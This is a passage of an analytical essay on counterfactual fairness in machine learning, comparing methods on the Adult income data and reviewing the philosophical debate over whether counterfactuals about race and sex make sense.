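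Kusner and colleagues give a less artificial example, about car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by color alone overcharges that race, which is unfair by this definition. If the insurer instead fits a linear model to both color and race, the model subtracts the part of the color preference that comes from race. The price then depends only on aggressiveness, which makes it fair by the same definition.

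The safest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but there may be few or none. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 law students. They believed that race and sex influence both college grades and entrance-exam scores, so they couldn't use those grades or scores directly. One of their models estimates an unrecorded quantity, which they call "knowledge", and predicts from that. Its typical error was 0.929, against 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. A second fair model, which used the parts of the grades and scores that race and sex didn't explain, had an error of 0.918. Both fair models were therefore slightly less accurate than the other two, and they are fair only if the assumed causes are right.

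### What data cannot settle

No experiment could fully confirm the equation for hours. If U is spread symmetrically around zero, and the true equation adds U for women but subtracts it for men, the distribution of hours is the same as before for both men and women. It would stay the same even if someone could assign sex at random. A woman who works 40 hours has U = 2. She would have worked 44 hours as a man under the original equation, but 40 under the new one, which is below the threshold. Both equations fit all the data, but they lead to different predictions for her.

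Kusner and colleagues accept this, calling such assumptions "in general unfalsifiable" and advising that those remaining after testing be treated as provisional conjecture. I would add that the analyst writes the equation expressing the conjecture, and the person in the record has no say in it.

The analyst also has to decide which of the recomputed differences are unfair, because the equations don't determine this. If the extra 4 hours reflect employers who give women shorter shifts, a fair model should undo them. If they reflect free choice, the analyst may prefer to leave hours as they are, which makes the input flip the right test. Kusner and colleagues discuss a case of this kind from the University of California, Berkeley, where women had lower admission rates in the 1970s because they tended to apply to more competitive courses. Their paper defines a variant of its criterion that leaves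 acceptable differences in place.

### Adjusting the other features

In practice nobody has the true equations, so researchers estimate the adjustments from data. Most methods assume that people keep their rank. If a woman works longer hours than 60% of women, her male counterpart works longer hours than 60% of men. As a formula,

T(x) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x))

where F₀(x) is the share of women with a value of x or less, and F₁⁻¹ finds the value that has the same share of men at or below it. If U has the same distribution in both groups, this turns 39 hours into 43, as the equation did. It also rules out the reversed equation by assumption, since that one turns the hardest-working women into the men with the shortest hours.

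Plečko and Meinshausen's fairadapt estimates how a woman's other features would change if she were a man, using a causal graph that the user supplies. It adjusts one feature at a time, starting with those nearest to sex in the graph. For each feature, it finds the woman's rank among women who share her values for that feature's causes, then gives her the value at the same rank among men whose values for those causes match her adjusted ones.

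Optimal transport doesn't need a graph, but the user has to choose how to measure the distance between people. The method pairs the whole population of women with the whole population of men so that the total distance between those paired is as small as possible, and each woman takes on the features of the men she is paired with. In *Adult Dataset*, a chapter of the e-book that accompanies their paper, Fernandes Machado and colleagues count a difference of one year in age as much as a difference of one hour of work. Without a graph to mark age and country of birth as unaffected by sex, a woman's male counterpart may be older than she is or come from another country.

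Sequential transport, Fernandes Machado and colleagues' own method, combines the two. It follows a graph, as fairadapt does, and moves one feature at a time. It is weaker on categorical features because categories have no natural ranks. For these features, the method estimates the probability of each category for a man with the adjusted values of the feature's causes, then draws a category at random using those probabilities. The draw for marital status does not use the woman's own marital status, so the method omits the step of inferring her background factors where it would matter most.

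They compared the methods on 2,000 Adult records, of which 662 describe women. They used two logistic regressions, one that received sex as an input and an "unaware" model, meaning one that does not receive the protected attribute. The table shows the average rise in women's predicted probability of a high income after each method changed them into men. The last two columns show the share of women that the model with sex as an input predicted to have a high income.

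| Change | Average rise, sex included | Average rise, unaware model | Predicted high, among women who earned over $50,000 | Predicted high, among other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 26% | 1% |
| Input flip | 0.05 | 0.00 | 44% | 2% |
| Optimal transport | 0.17 | 0.12 | 67% | 15% |
| fairadapt | 0.24 | 0.20 | 74% | 23% |
| Sequential transport | 0.29 | 0.25 | 61% | 32% |

Flipping sex alone shows a much smaller difference than any other method. In the unaware model it must show none, because there is no sex column to edit. This does not establish whether the remaining gap reflects discrimination through other features.

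The three larger estimates don't agree well, though. The average rise under sequential transport is 70% larger than under optimal transport. Some of the estimates may also be too high. About 8% of the women in the sample and 30% of the men earned over $50,000, and a logistic regression that includes sex should give average predictions close to those shares. Adding 0.29 to the women's average gives roughly 0.37, which is noticeably higher than the average for the real men. The random draws or the small sample could be responsible. Only 54 of the women had high incomes, so the fourth column is based on very few people.

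On other data the methods sometimes agree. For Black law students, with only two features to adjust, all three methods gave an average rise between 0.37 and 0.39, compared with 0.22 from flipping race alone. For a criminal-justice dataset, even the direction of the change differed between methods. Changing non-white defendants to white lowered the average predicted risk of reoffending by 0.07 under optimal transport and by 0.02 under fairadapt, but raised it by 0.02 under sequential transport.

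The choice of graph also matters, to varying degrees. Fernandes Machado and colleagues simulated a person with a score of 18.2% and two features that depend on group membership. The counterfactual score was 61.4% if the first feature caused the second and 56.3% if the second caused the first. In another simulation, the two features were unrelated within each group, and a wrong arrow between them made little difference.

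For Adult, they assumed the graph that Plečko and Meinshausen had used. The graph could instead be learned from the data, but the result depends on the procedure. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies three widely used procedures to the same Adult features and uses their disagreement to show that the choice of procedure affects what an analyst can claim about fairness. The data also lack possible causes of income, such as inherited wealth, and no procedure can recover them.

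### Matching with a real person

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, avoid inventing people by pairing each person with the most similar real person from the other group. They designed the method for credit decisions and tested it on Adult, among other datasets. Both people must have the same true outcome, so a woman who earned over $50,000 is paired with a man who did too. Among those men, the method picks the one closest to her on a list of "financial features", and it can reject a match that is too distant.

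Domain experts choose the features to match on. A feature qualifies if it reflects merit, lending law permits its use, and it isn't a strong proxy for a protected attribute. For Adult, Popoola and Sheppard chose capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation, and excluded education and marital status as possible proxies. They write that they "do not claim causal counterfactual validity", and they are right not to. Matching on hours pairs the woman who works 39 hours with a real man who works 39 hours, but neither he nor the record produced by flipping her sex in the input is the man she would have been.

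Requiring the same outcome has a drawback too, because it can hide the effect of discrimination. If discrimination kept a woman's income under $50,000, the method pairs her with a man who also earned under $50,000, but for some other reason.

Popoola and Sheppard use the pairs to compare explanations as well as predictions. For each partner, they calculate how much every feature contributed to the model's output, then score the difference between the two sets of contributions from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). An ordinary neural network scored 0.48 on Adult, and 68% of people received the same prediction as their partner but with substantially different contributions. When they penalized such differences during training, the score fell to 0.08 and the share to 1%. The network became slightly worse at ranking high earners above low earners, falling from 0.907 to 0.876 on a scale where 1 is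 perfect. The results for US mortgage data are less clear because the table gives a final score of 0.16 and the text gives 0.26.

I doubt that the 68% measures unequal treatment alone.

A single woman may be paired with a married man, because marital status isn't on the list. A model that treats marriage the same way for both sexes would still show different contributions for the two of them. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that such differences within a pair can raise the score, and say that better matches reduce the problem.

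### Does explaining a model require a causal model?

Wachter and colleagues hold that explaining a model's output doesn't require knowing what else would change if a person's sex or race were different. They compare their explanations to statements about what someone, S, would have believed if the facts had been different. Such statements "only describe S's beliefs", so they can be true regardless of what causes what in the world. If a model takes the place of S, one only needs to know what the model returns for the altered data.

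Wachter and colleagues look for changes that produce a different decision. They distinguish this aim from that of Kusner and colleagues, who change a person's race or sex and require the decision to stay the same. Chris Russell co-wrote both papers, which are consistent because their aims differ.

The defense works for describing the model, because the income rule would have predicted a high income for the woman at 41 hours whether her hours depend on her sex or on something else. It also works for checking whether a model responds directly to the sex column in a particular case, which is what the input flip and the restoring test do.

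Even so, choosing a counterfactual takes some knowledge of the world. In a discussion of images that fool a classifier, Wachter and colleagues write that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as its closeness to the original. A record of a female husband does not meet that requirement. Excluding such records requires a rule about which ones make sense, but not a full causal model.

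The defense is weaker for recourse. "Work 41 hours and the prediction will change" is reliable advice only if the woman's other features stay the same when she works longer. If she has to change jobs to get the hours, her occupation changes too, which may also affect the prediction if the model uses occupation.

It fails for claims about how she would have fared as a man. Suppose a lender used the hours rule and told her that her sex made no difference. This is true of the rule, which doesn't use sex as an input. But she would probably take it to mean that she would have been turned down as a man too, when according to the causal model she would have been accepted.

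### Why marital status is harder

In the Adult graph that Fernandes Machado and colleagues use, sex affects other variables, but none of them affect it. It is disputed whether we can coherently suppose that someone had been of another sex or race, but at least a pay rise doesn't change either. In the same graph, sex, age and country of birth affect marital status, which in turn affects education, type of employer, hours, occupation and income.

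The graph has an arrow from marital status to income but none from income back to marital status, although money plausibly affects whether people marry and stay married. Adding that arrow would create a loop, which this kind of model can't contain.

A causal graph that leaves out income's effect on marriage can distort the counterfactual. Suppose that marriage has no effect on income, but people with high incomes are more likely to marry. Married people in the data will then earn more, and a method that follows the graph will attribute the whole difference to marriage. If the counterfactual changes a single woman's status to married, the method will wrongly raise her income. The arrow from marital status to education causes a similar problem. Many people finish their education before they marry, yet changing their marital status in the counterfactual could also change their completed schooling.

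Knowing when each event happened would help, because earnings at 25 can affect marriage at 28, which can affect earnings at 35, without creating a loop in the causal graph. But the Adult dataset describes each person at a single point in time, so it can't separate the effect of earlier earnings on marriage from the effect of marriage on later earnings.

Treating marital status as protected raises a further difficulty for counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues expect the causes of a protected attribute to be protected too, so that protecting a person's race, for example, means also protecting the mother's race. For marital status, those causes would include age, sex and country of birth, which seems reasonable, but also past income, which a lender could hardly agree to ignore.

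## Does it make sense to suppose that someone had been of another race?

Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether it makes sense to suppose that a person had been of another race. It does make sense to suppose that a form, a résumé or a first impression had indicated another race, because someone can change what it indicates and leave nearly everything else the same.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss Nora, a Latina mortgage applicant who earns $40,000 a year. An automated system turns her down. One explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000. Another is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. The explanations look alike, and software can produce either, but Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that the second has a definite meaning.

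Several authors have developed this objection in different forms. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The sentence about race asks us to change one trait of Nora's and keep the rest of her as she is.
2. Race is a position in a society with a particular history. It isn't a trait that a person has independently of that society.
3. Holding that position has shaped Nora's schooling, savings, neighborhood and job, and it affects what other people take those facts to mean. Removing the position removes much of what we were supposed to keep.
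4. So either the sentence supposes nothing definite, or it treats being Latina as a matter of skin color or ancestry alone, which is a crude biological view of race.

### No causation without manipulation

Statisticians raised a simpler objection first. In their standard definition, the effect of a treatment on a person u is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

where Y_t(u) is her outcome with the treatment and Y_c(u) is her outcome without it. Nobody ever sees both, but an experimenter who assigns a drug at random can estimate the average difference. The definition needs a person who could have gone either way. Paul Holland's 1986 paper "Statistics and Causal Inference" sums this up in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes Holland's reason for excluding attributes such as race: for an attribute to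 change, the unit itself would have to change and "no longer be the same unit".

The slogan doesn't show that the sentence about Nora makes no sense. Physicists can say what the tides would be like without the moon, even though nobody can remove it. Kohler-Hausmann also thinks that practical limits on manipulation are irrelevant. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, sets aside whether Nora would still be Nora and asks whether her race could vary independently of her other properties. If belonging to another group meant being different in every respect, we couldn't tell whether her group had caused the rejection or was only a sign of it.

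The change also has to be relevant to the question. Suppose someone could change a future child's race, understood biologically, by altering the fetus's genes. Weinberger points out that a job candidate still couldn't learn from this whether an employer discriminated against her last week. If she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she would probably never have applied for that job.

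### How much of Nora would have to go

Kohler-Hausmann answers Weinberger's question by arguing that race can't vary on its own, because of what it is. She is a constructivist, meaning she thinks slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories and made certain features of people's appearance matter.

She compares the supposition to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington Metro on January 20, 2017, if Hillary Clinton had become president that day. For Clinton to have become president, the election would have had to go differently, and perhaps the campaign too. Philosophers call this backtracking. To suppose that a Black man of 23 is white at that moment, we would likewise have to change his upbringing, which we could do in many ways.

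One could accept this and let the rest of his life change, as a causal counterfactual does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that letting it change doesn't help, because causal models assume modularity, which means that each arrow in the graph stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the Berkeley admissions case from the previous section, in which the gap between men (44% accepted) and women (35%) disappeared within departments. The usual graph has an arrow from sex to admission, and another from sex to choice of department, which in turn affects admission. This only works if sex is separate from its effects, and would stay the same even if men no longer applied to mathematics more often than women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the expectation that mathematics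 is for men is part of what being a man means in this society. In their terms, it is a constituent of sex as a social status, not one of its effects.

Religion makes the distinction easier to see. It would be odd to say that being Catholic causes someone to accept the pope's authority and go to Mass, because these beliefs and practices are much of what Catholicism consists of. In a modular model, we could have every Catholic go to synagogue on Saturday and still treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to taking a hydrogen atom out of a water molecule, which leaves hydroxide, with properties of its own.

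This is a problem for the previous section's invented equation for working hours, hours = 38 + 4·male + U. That example changed a woman's sex to male but kept her U, which stood for things like health and ambition. If being a woman in a particular society partly shaped her ambition, it isn't clear what it would mean for a man to have the same U. The equation still gives 43 hours, but that result may not describe any man she could have been.

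The argument is stronger about categories than about individuals, though. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic, Clara, can reject the pope and skip Mass without changing Catholicism. Likewise, the category "Latina" would still exist if Nora had never belonged to it. So we can understand the sentence about Nora without supposing a society in which race means something else. But to work out what she would have been like, we usually have to compare groups. For example, the 4 extra hours in the equation are supposed to come from what being a man does in general. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's doubts about categories therefore apply to the individual case too, but only when someone tries to calculate the answer.

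*Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues, more modestly, that race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause, so it is reasonable to make no judgment about whether race is one. Even this would undermine a causal counterfactual, which has to assume that race is a cause.

### Three views of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views of what race is and ask, by elimination, which could support the sentence about Nora.

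On the biological view, races are inherited kinds that differ in features such as skin color, hair texture and eye form. Skeptics say there are no races, because nothing in geography, appearance or genealogy divides people into such kinds. Constructivists also reject the biological view, but they keep the concept of race because societies rank people by ancestry and appearance, and it's hard to fight that hierarchy without naming it.

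Skepticism about race can't support the sentence, since on that view there is no race Nora could have belonged to. Constructivism, as Kasirzadeh and Smart understand it, ties race to the purpose of fighting injustice, so race arguably can't vary apart from that purpose. "Perhaps" only the biological view can support the sentence, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated and likely to exaggerate associations that injustice produced.

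The step about constructivism is weak, because someone who thinks race is a social position can still ask how a person would have fared in a different position, as people do about class or caste. This question doesn't reduce race to skin color, though it may be very hard to answer, for the reasons Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same. This better describes an input flip, because counterfactual fairness holds only the background factors fixed. Their objection to keeping the rest of a person's life the same therefore applies mainly to input flips.

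### Which possible world is nearest?

Their other argument would apply even if everyone agreed about race. According to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where X happens, Y happens in the ones most similar to ours. So someone has to decide what counts as similar.

In a well-known example, "If Richard Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where he pressed the button and it failed would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, which seems to make the sentence false. Lewis responded with an order of priorities: first avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then match as much of history as possible exactly, then avoid small violations, and only then look for approximate similarity. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask how anyone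 could apply these priorities to social categories.

We can imagine two worlds in which Nora isn't Latina. In one, she has the same address, savings and income of $40,000. In the other, she grew up in a white family in a richer neighborhood and earns $60,000. The first world matches more of the facts about Nora, while the second fits better with how lives in her society tend to go. If the lender looks only at income, she is turned down in the first world and gets the loan in the second. Unless we choose between these worlds, the claim that Nora would have gotten the loan if she weren't Latina is neither true nor false.

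Software for generating counterfactuals makes that choice through a distance formula that someone picked. DiCE adds one sixth to the distance for a change of race, whoever the person is and whatever race has meant in their life. Judea Pearl suggests that people can agree on what is similar because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different standpoints, and that a theory about how minds handle counterfactuals wouldn't settle which choice is ethical.

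They don't ask for a ban. Instead, they list ten kinds of assumption that designers should make explicit before using such counterfactuals:

- **Race itself:** What do the designers take race to be, why do they prefer that view, and whom did they consult?
- **Method:** Are they using possible worlds or a causal model, and would the sentence about Nora still be true under the other approach?
- **Similarity:** What makes two worlds similar, and what justifies keeping nearly everything about a person fixed?
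- **Consequences:** What does a variable for race leave out, how does race work in this setting, and could the chosen view of it do harm?

The list exposes hidden choices but gives no standard for judging the answers. Even one question is hard to answer for the Adult dataset. The 31-year-old man in DiCE's manual, whose race is "other" in the simplified data, could be Black, Asian or Native American in the original file. Supposing that he had been white at least identifies a group that people belong to, but changing someone's race from white to "other" doesn't specify which group that person would have belonged to.

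### Changing what an employer perceives

The objection assumes that the change must happen to Nora. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose to study a change in how the decision-maker perceives a person's race. Perceptions can change without altering anyone's past, and they occur at a particular time, so whatever happened before then, including the person's education and work history, can stay fixed.

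Experiments with résumés come closest to this proposal. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested a white or a Black applicant. Names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker got more callbacks than names such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. According to Weinberger, the economists started with names from birth certificates, then surveyed people about which race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome were disproportionately Black names, but respondents didn't recognize them as such, so the economists left them out.

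This experiment changed only the names on applications from invented people, so it did not change anyone's race. It shows that employers respond to a name that suggests a race, and we can draw that conclusion without imagining how Lakisha would have grown up as Emily.

Kohler-Hausmann doubts that everything else stays the same even here, because an employer may imagine candidates who differ in more than race when reading otherwise identical text. An employer who knows that a city's schools are segregated may interpret the same high-school diploma differently under Emily's name than under Lakisha's. If the researcher gives Lakisha a diploma from a mostly white school, the employer may make other assumptions about her.

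Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the move to perceived race for a different reason. They write that people don't agree on a perception of race, so we must first decide what race is. This seems hasty, because Bertrand and Mullainathan could find out which names people took to be Black without having a theory of race themselves.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, accept that much and develop a better objection. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who waves a stick and mutters, with or without a pointed hat and warts. The anthropologist needn't believe in witches to do this, but she can't say what her experiment changed unless she knows what the hat and warts lead people to believe. People may see a witch casting a spell when the woman has them, whereas without them they see a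 woman waving a stick and talking to herself.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record. A researcher has to decide whether these beliefs are part of perceiving race. If they are, a study that removes their influence measures only part of the effect of race, and if they aren't, a study that ignores them counts too much as the effect of race. Adding the same information to two people's case files doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two men, one white and one Black, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black part of Brooklyn. The location is the same in both files, but it makes the white man seem out of place and the Black man seem expected.

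Even so, Kohler-Hausmann thinks such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. The title of her article refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and explores New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. She accepts that he would have had to pay for the newspaper as a Black man. But the same could be true of a man with freckles if the shopkeeper disliked them, and we wouldn't see the same wrong in it. We recognize discrimination in the sketch because we know what being Black or white has meant in the United States and think it wrong to act on that. She thinks résumé studies are persuasive because most people already agree that applicants with the same qualifications deserve equal treatment.

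This narrows the disagreement considerably. Kohler-Hausmann keeps the counterfactual about the newspaper, and her opponents can accept that calling the difference discrimination requires a moral premise. The two sides still disagree about whether the experiment isolates an effect of race.

### A bundle of sticks

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) challenge the assumption that race has to change all at once or not at all. They treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary separately, such as a person's name, dialect or neighborhood. They think constructivism makes this possible, because a social construct can have parts that a fixed biological essence would not.

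*Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), shows how closely some of these elements follow race. About 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black and 5% are white, while 98% of those with the surname Yoder are white. The slides also show that the elements can vary in how much they explain economic differences. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more than racial categories do, while in Guatemala the categories explain more. Wasow and Sen call the approach a "partial solution", which seems fair, since an experiment with names tests only one element of the bundle.

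Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, welcomed an early version of the idea but suspected that researchers were changing the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself or any of its sticks. Kohler-Hausmann worries that the metaphor suggests someone could change one stick and the whole bundle would keep its meaning and effects. The bundle may have that meaning and those effects only because of its parts and how they fit together.

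Weinberger objects that a name is evidence of race, not a part of it. The names that Bertrand and Mullainathan rejected for their experiment support this. If names are parts of race, Maurice is as much a part of it as Jamal is, but Maurice was useless in the experiment because employers wouldn't have taken it as a sign that the applicant was Black.

### Changing the signal

Weinberger's proposal uses three variables: a category C (such as race), a signal S (such as a name), and an outcome Y (such as a callback). The experimenter leaves C alone and changes S to the value it would have had if C had been different. Any resulting change in Y counts as an effect of C through S.

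Weinberger replies to the claim that counterfactuals about race must rely on a biological view of it. Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. She argued that an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss what it means to be a Royal. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to test whether people treat Royals differently. The test works because people take the cape as a sign of rank, even if there is more to rank than wearing a cape.

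Art is a less fanciful example. An original painting is worth far more than a nearly identical forgery only because of how people value art. We can't turn an original into a forgery, but we could list it as one and see what buyers offer. So authenticity can be socially important and still differ from the label.

Sometimes the experimenter can block the signal instead of changing it. One study compared the drivers police stopped by day with those they stopped by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial gap by day would suggest that officers are using race.

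The method works best when there are few signals, and Weinberger acknowledges its limits. In 2017, a group of academics staged the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 with the sexes reversed, using the candidates' own words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original. This doesn't show that sexism played no part, because a constant smile looks different on a man. The actor could smile less, but then other gestures would need adjusting too, and soon nothing would be held fixed. The same problem can arise in a job interview, where an employer may call a joke inappropriate from one candidate and not from another. Weinberger also accepts that the method can't separate race from class, since choosing the signals already requires deciding which belong to race and which to class.

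Weinberger argues that giving up on such tests would be worse than using them despite these limits. An employer may turn down a candidate out of personal dislike, and without some test for whether race made a difference, we couldn't tell personal dislike from discrimination.

### Supposing only that the file was different

A defender of counterfactual explanations can also reply that the sentence is about the model's input, not Nora's life. A trained model receives race as one of several codes, so "had she not been Latina" would be shorthand for "had her file contained a different code". The truth of the sentence would then depend on two runs of the model, not on a theory of race or a choice between possible worlds. Wachter and colleagues hold a similar view, that a counterfactual can describe what a model would return without describing the world.

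This reply also avoids much of the difficulty about perception. An employer who sees the name may view the diploma differently, but in an income model the education column keeps its value when the race column changes. The model may combine the two in complicated ways, but we can find out how by running it on every combination of their values. A language model that reads whole résumés is more like the employer, because a name can suggest class or age as well as race.

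The reduced sentence is much less informative. Nora will probably take it to mean how she would have fared as a white woman, but it doesn't tell her that, and it doesn't establish that she suffered discrimination. A model with a column for freckles could also give a different result when that column changes, and explaining why the race column is worse requires the social knowledge that this reply was meant to do without. The sentence is still worth having if it is worded honestly, as "if your file had said white" rather than "if you had been white".

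The race recorded in the data may also depend on other things about the person. Kohler-Hausmann cites research by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that how others classify a person's race can change with the person's success, and that high-status people are more likely to be classified as white. So where an official or an interviewer fills in the race column, a person's income may have influenced the entry that the model uses to predict it.

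### Sex and marital status

Much of the objection also applies to sex. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who go to job interviews with the same résumé and wearing the same skirt. They differ in more than their sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. Whether an employer who prefers the woman is discriminating depends on what we think employers are entitled to expect people to wear.

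But the charge of relying on crude biology is weaker for sex than for race. Sex has a bodily side that scientists don't regard as a fiction, so "if she had had a male body" supposes something fairly definite, though income models and employers mostly respond to other things. Researchers can also compare people's lives before and after they transition. But a transition usually changes a person's name, clothes and documents too, and it leaves their earlier life in place, so even this isn't a change of sex alone.

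Sex and marriage also depend on each other. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, but not if he had been a woman married to a woman. Both comparisons change his sex, but the first keeps his spouse the same and the second keeps him in a same-sex marriage. The facts about him don't determine which comparison is right. The same ambiguity affects every married person in Adult. No US state allowed same-sex couples to marry in 1994, so turning a married man into a woman requires either a different spouse or a marriage that didn't legally exist.

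Holland's objection fails for marital status, because people marry and divorce and remain the same people. Being a spouse, like being a Catholic, is largely a matter of law and custom, but there are rules for entering and leaving a marriage, and we know roughly what stays the same when someone marries or divorces. If the single woman of 22 from the first section married tomorrow, she would keep her schooling, her past and, at least for a while, her job.

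In the Adult data, "married" covers newlyweds and people who have been married for 40 years, and the model learned from both. "Divorced" and "widowed" describe a past as well as a present, so changing a 60-year-old man from never married to widowed means supposing that he married and his spouse died. Weinberger notes that some variables are hard to manipulate because there are too many ways to do it, with different effects, and marital status is one of them. Specifying the change more precisely, as in "if she married tomorrow", solves that problem, but the data still can't show whether her income would rise.

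## Can counterfactuals reveal discrimination through proxies?

Counterfactuals can show that a model disadvantages women through features other than sex, but they can't show whether there is a legitimate reason to use those features. The question arises for unaware models, which have no race or sex column for a counterfactual to change. These models may still receive "Husband", occupation or weekly hours, all of which carry some information about sex.

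In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues removed sex and marital status from the Adult dataset, then trained a classifier to guess each person's sex from the remaining columns. It was right about 85% of the time, while always guessing "male" would have been right 68% of the time. They don't list the relationship column among those removed, so its values "Husband" and "Wife" probably accounted for much of that accuracy. In a second version of the data, they also removed age, race and every feature that correlated strongly with a protected attribute. The classifier was still right about 75% of the time using only education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, and capital gains and losses.

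### Four definitions of a proxy

Sonna and Grastien (2025) observe in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* that researchers agree proxies are a problem but haven't settled on a formal definition of when using one becomes discrimination. Definitions can be based on association, causation, why a feature is predictive, or intent, and these lead to different conclusions about whether using marital status in the Adult dataset is proxy discrimination. The differences matter only if marital status isn't itself protected, because otherwise a model that uses the column relies on a protected attribute directly.

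The loosest definition of a proxy is based on association. Cornacchia and colleagues call a set of features a proxy if some function of them gives the protected attribute. A strict reading covers "Husband", which *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) found only among men in Adult. It doesn't cover "married", since women marry too. A looser reading also covers "married", because a larger share of men than women in Adult are married.

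That difference is odd because same-sex couples couldn't marry in 1994, so about as many men as women were married, and knowing that an adult is married should reveal little about their sex. Much of the link between marriage and sex in the Adult dataset must come from how its records were selected. Only people with some work and some income were included, which seems to have left out many wives.

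On a causal definition, a feature is a proxy if the protected attribute affects it and it affects the prediction. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, rules out this influence. The graph that Fernandes Machado and colleagues use for Adult has an arrow from sex to marital status, so marital status counts as a proxy for sex. But if the two are linked because of how the records were selected, the arrow is wrong, and marital status isn't a causal proxy for sex, however well it predicts sex in Adult.

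Another definition counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts because it stands in for the group. Goethals and colleagues borrow the example of height, which may be a reasonable criterion for hiring a firefighter but would only stand in for sex when hiring a chief executive.

Cornacchia and colleagues report two figures that allow a rough test of whether marital status is only a proxy for sex. In Adult, the share of high earners is 19.9 percentage points higher among men than among women, and 37.8 points higher among married people than among unmarried people. If marriage predicted income only by indicating sex, the gap between married and unmarried people couldn't exceed 19.9 points, even if every married person were a man and every unmarried person a woman. So marriage carries information about income beyond what it indicates about sex. That information could still reflect discrimination.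 Married people tend to be older, which could explain part of the gap, but so could employers who favor married men. Adult's label records the person's own income, so the fact that couples often have two incomes can't justify using marriage here, though it might matter to a lender.

Under a definition based on intent, a feature is a proxy if someone used it in order to sort people by the protected attribute. The standard example is redlining, in which lenders used postal codes as a substitute for race. This definition excludes marital status in Adult, because the column came with the survey and the training algorithm optimizes only for accuracy. It also excludes "Husband", although that is the most obvious proxy in the file. The definition is therefore more useful for judging what lenders do than what trained models do.

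### Comparing the explanations that men and women get

PreCoF (predictive counterfactual fairness) checks first for direct use of the protected attribute, then for proxies. Goethals and colleagues tested it on Adult with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

The researchers first gave the model sex as an input and flipped it for everyone predicted to have a low income. This changed the prediction to high income for 13 women and one man. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), a survey of such methods, treats counterfactuals of this kind as a sign of direct discrimination.

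They then retrained the model without sex. For each person with a low prediction, they changed one feature at a time and recorded which changes were enough to produce a high one. For numerical features they tried the values that divide the data into tenths, and for categories up to ten of the most common values. For a feature j and a group g,

CoF(j, g) = (low-prediction members of g for whom changing j alone is enough) / (all low-prediction members of g)

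PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, women) − CoF(j, men)

Suppose an employer rejected 100 women and 100 men. If being taller would have been enough to get all of the women and 10 of the men hired, the PreCoF of height is 90 percentage points.

A small invented dataset shows why this differs from looking for correlations. Five boys and five girls attend one of two schools, and a model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend the second school or have a low IQ. It predicts that two boys and one girl will pass, although two boys and three girls really passed. Changing school would reverse the prediction for all four girls predicted to fail, but for only one of the three boys. School therefore gets the highest score, two thirds. Only boys play football or basketball and only girls dance or play music, so hobby reveals each pupil's sex, but it scores zero because the model doesn't use it. An older method,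 which looks for features that would statistically account for the gap between boys and girls, attributes the whole gap to hobby.

In the Adult dataset, marital status had the highest score. The changes most over-represented among women were to "married to a civilian spouse" and to "Husband". A search limited to realistic people could hardly have found the change to "Husband", because it describes a woman as a husband. Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow such changes. They point out that if every man in a dataset were tall and every woman short, a search limited to realistic people could never show that being taller would have helped a woman.

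Removing the suspect columns made almost no difference.

| Features removed | Men with a high prediction | Women with a high prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
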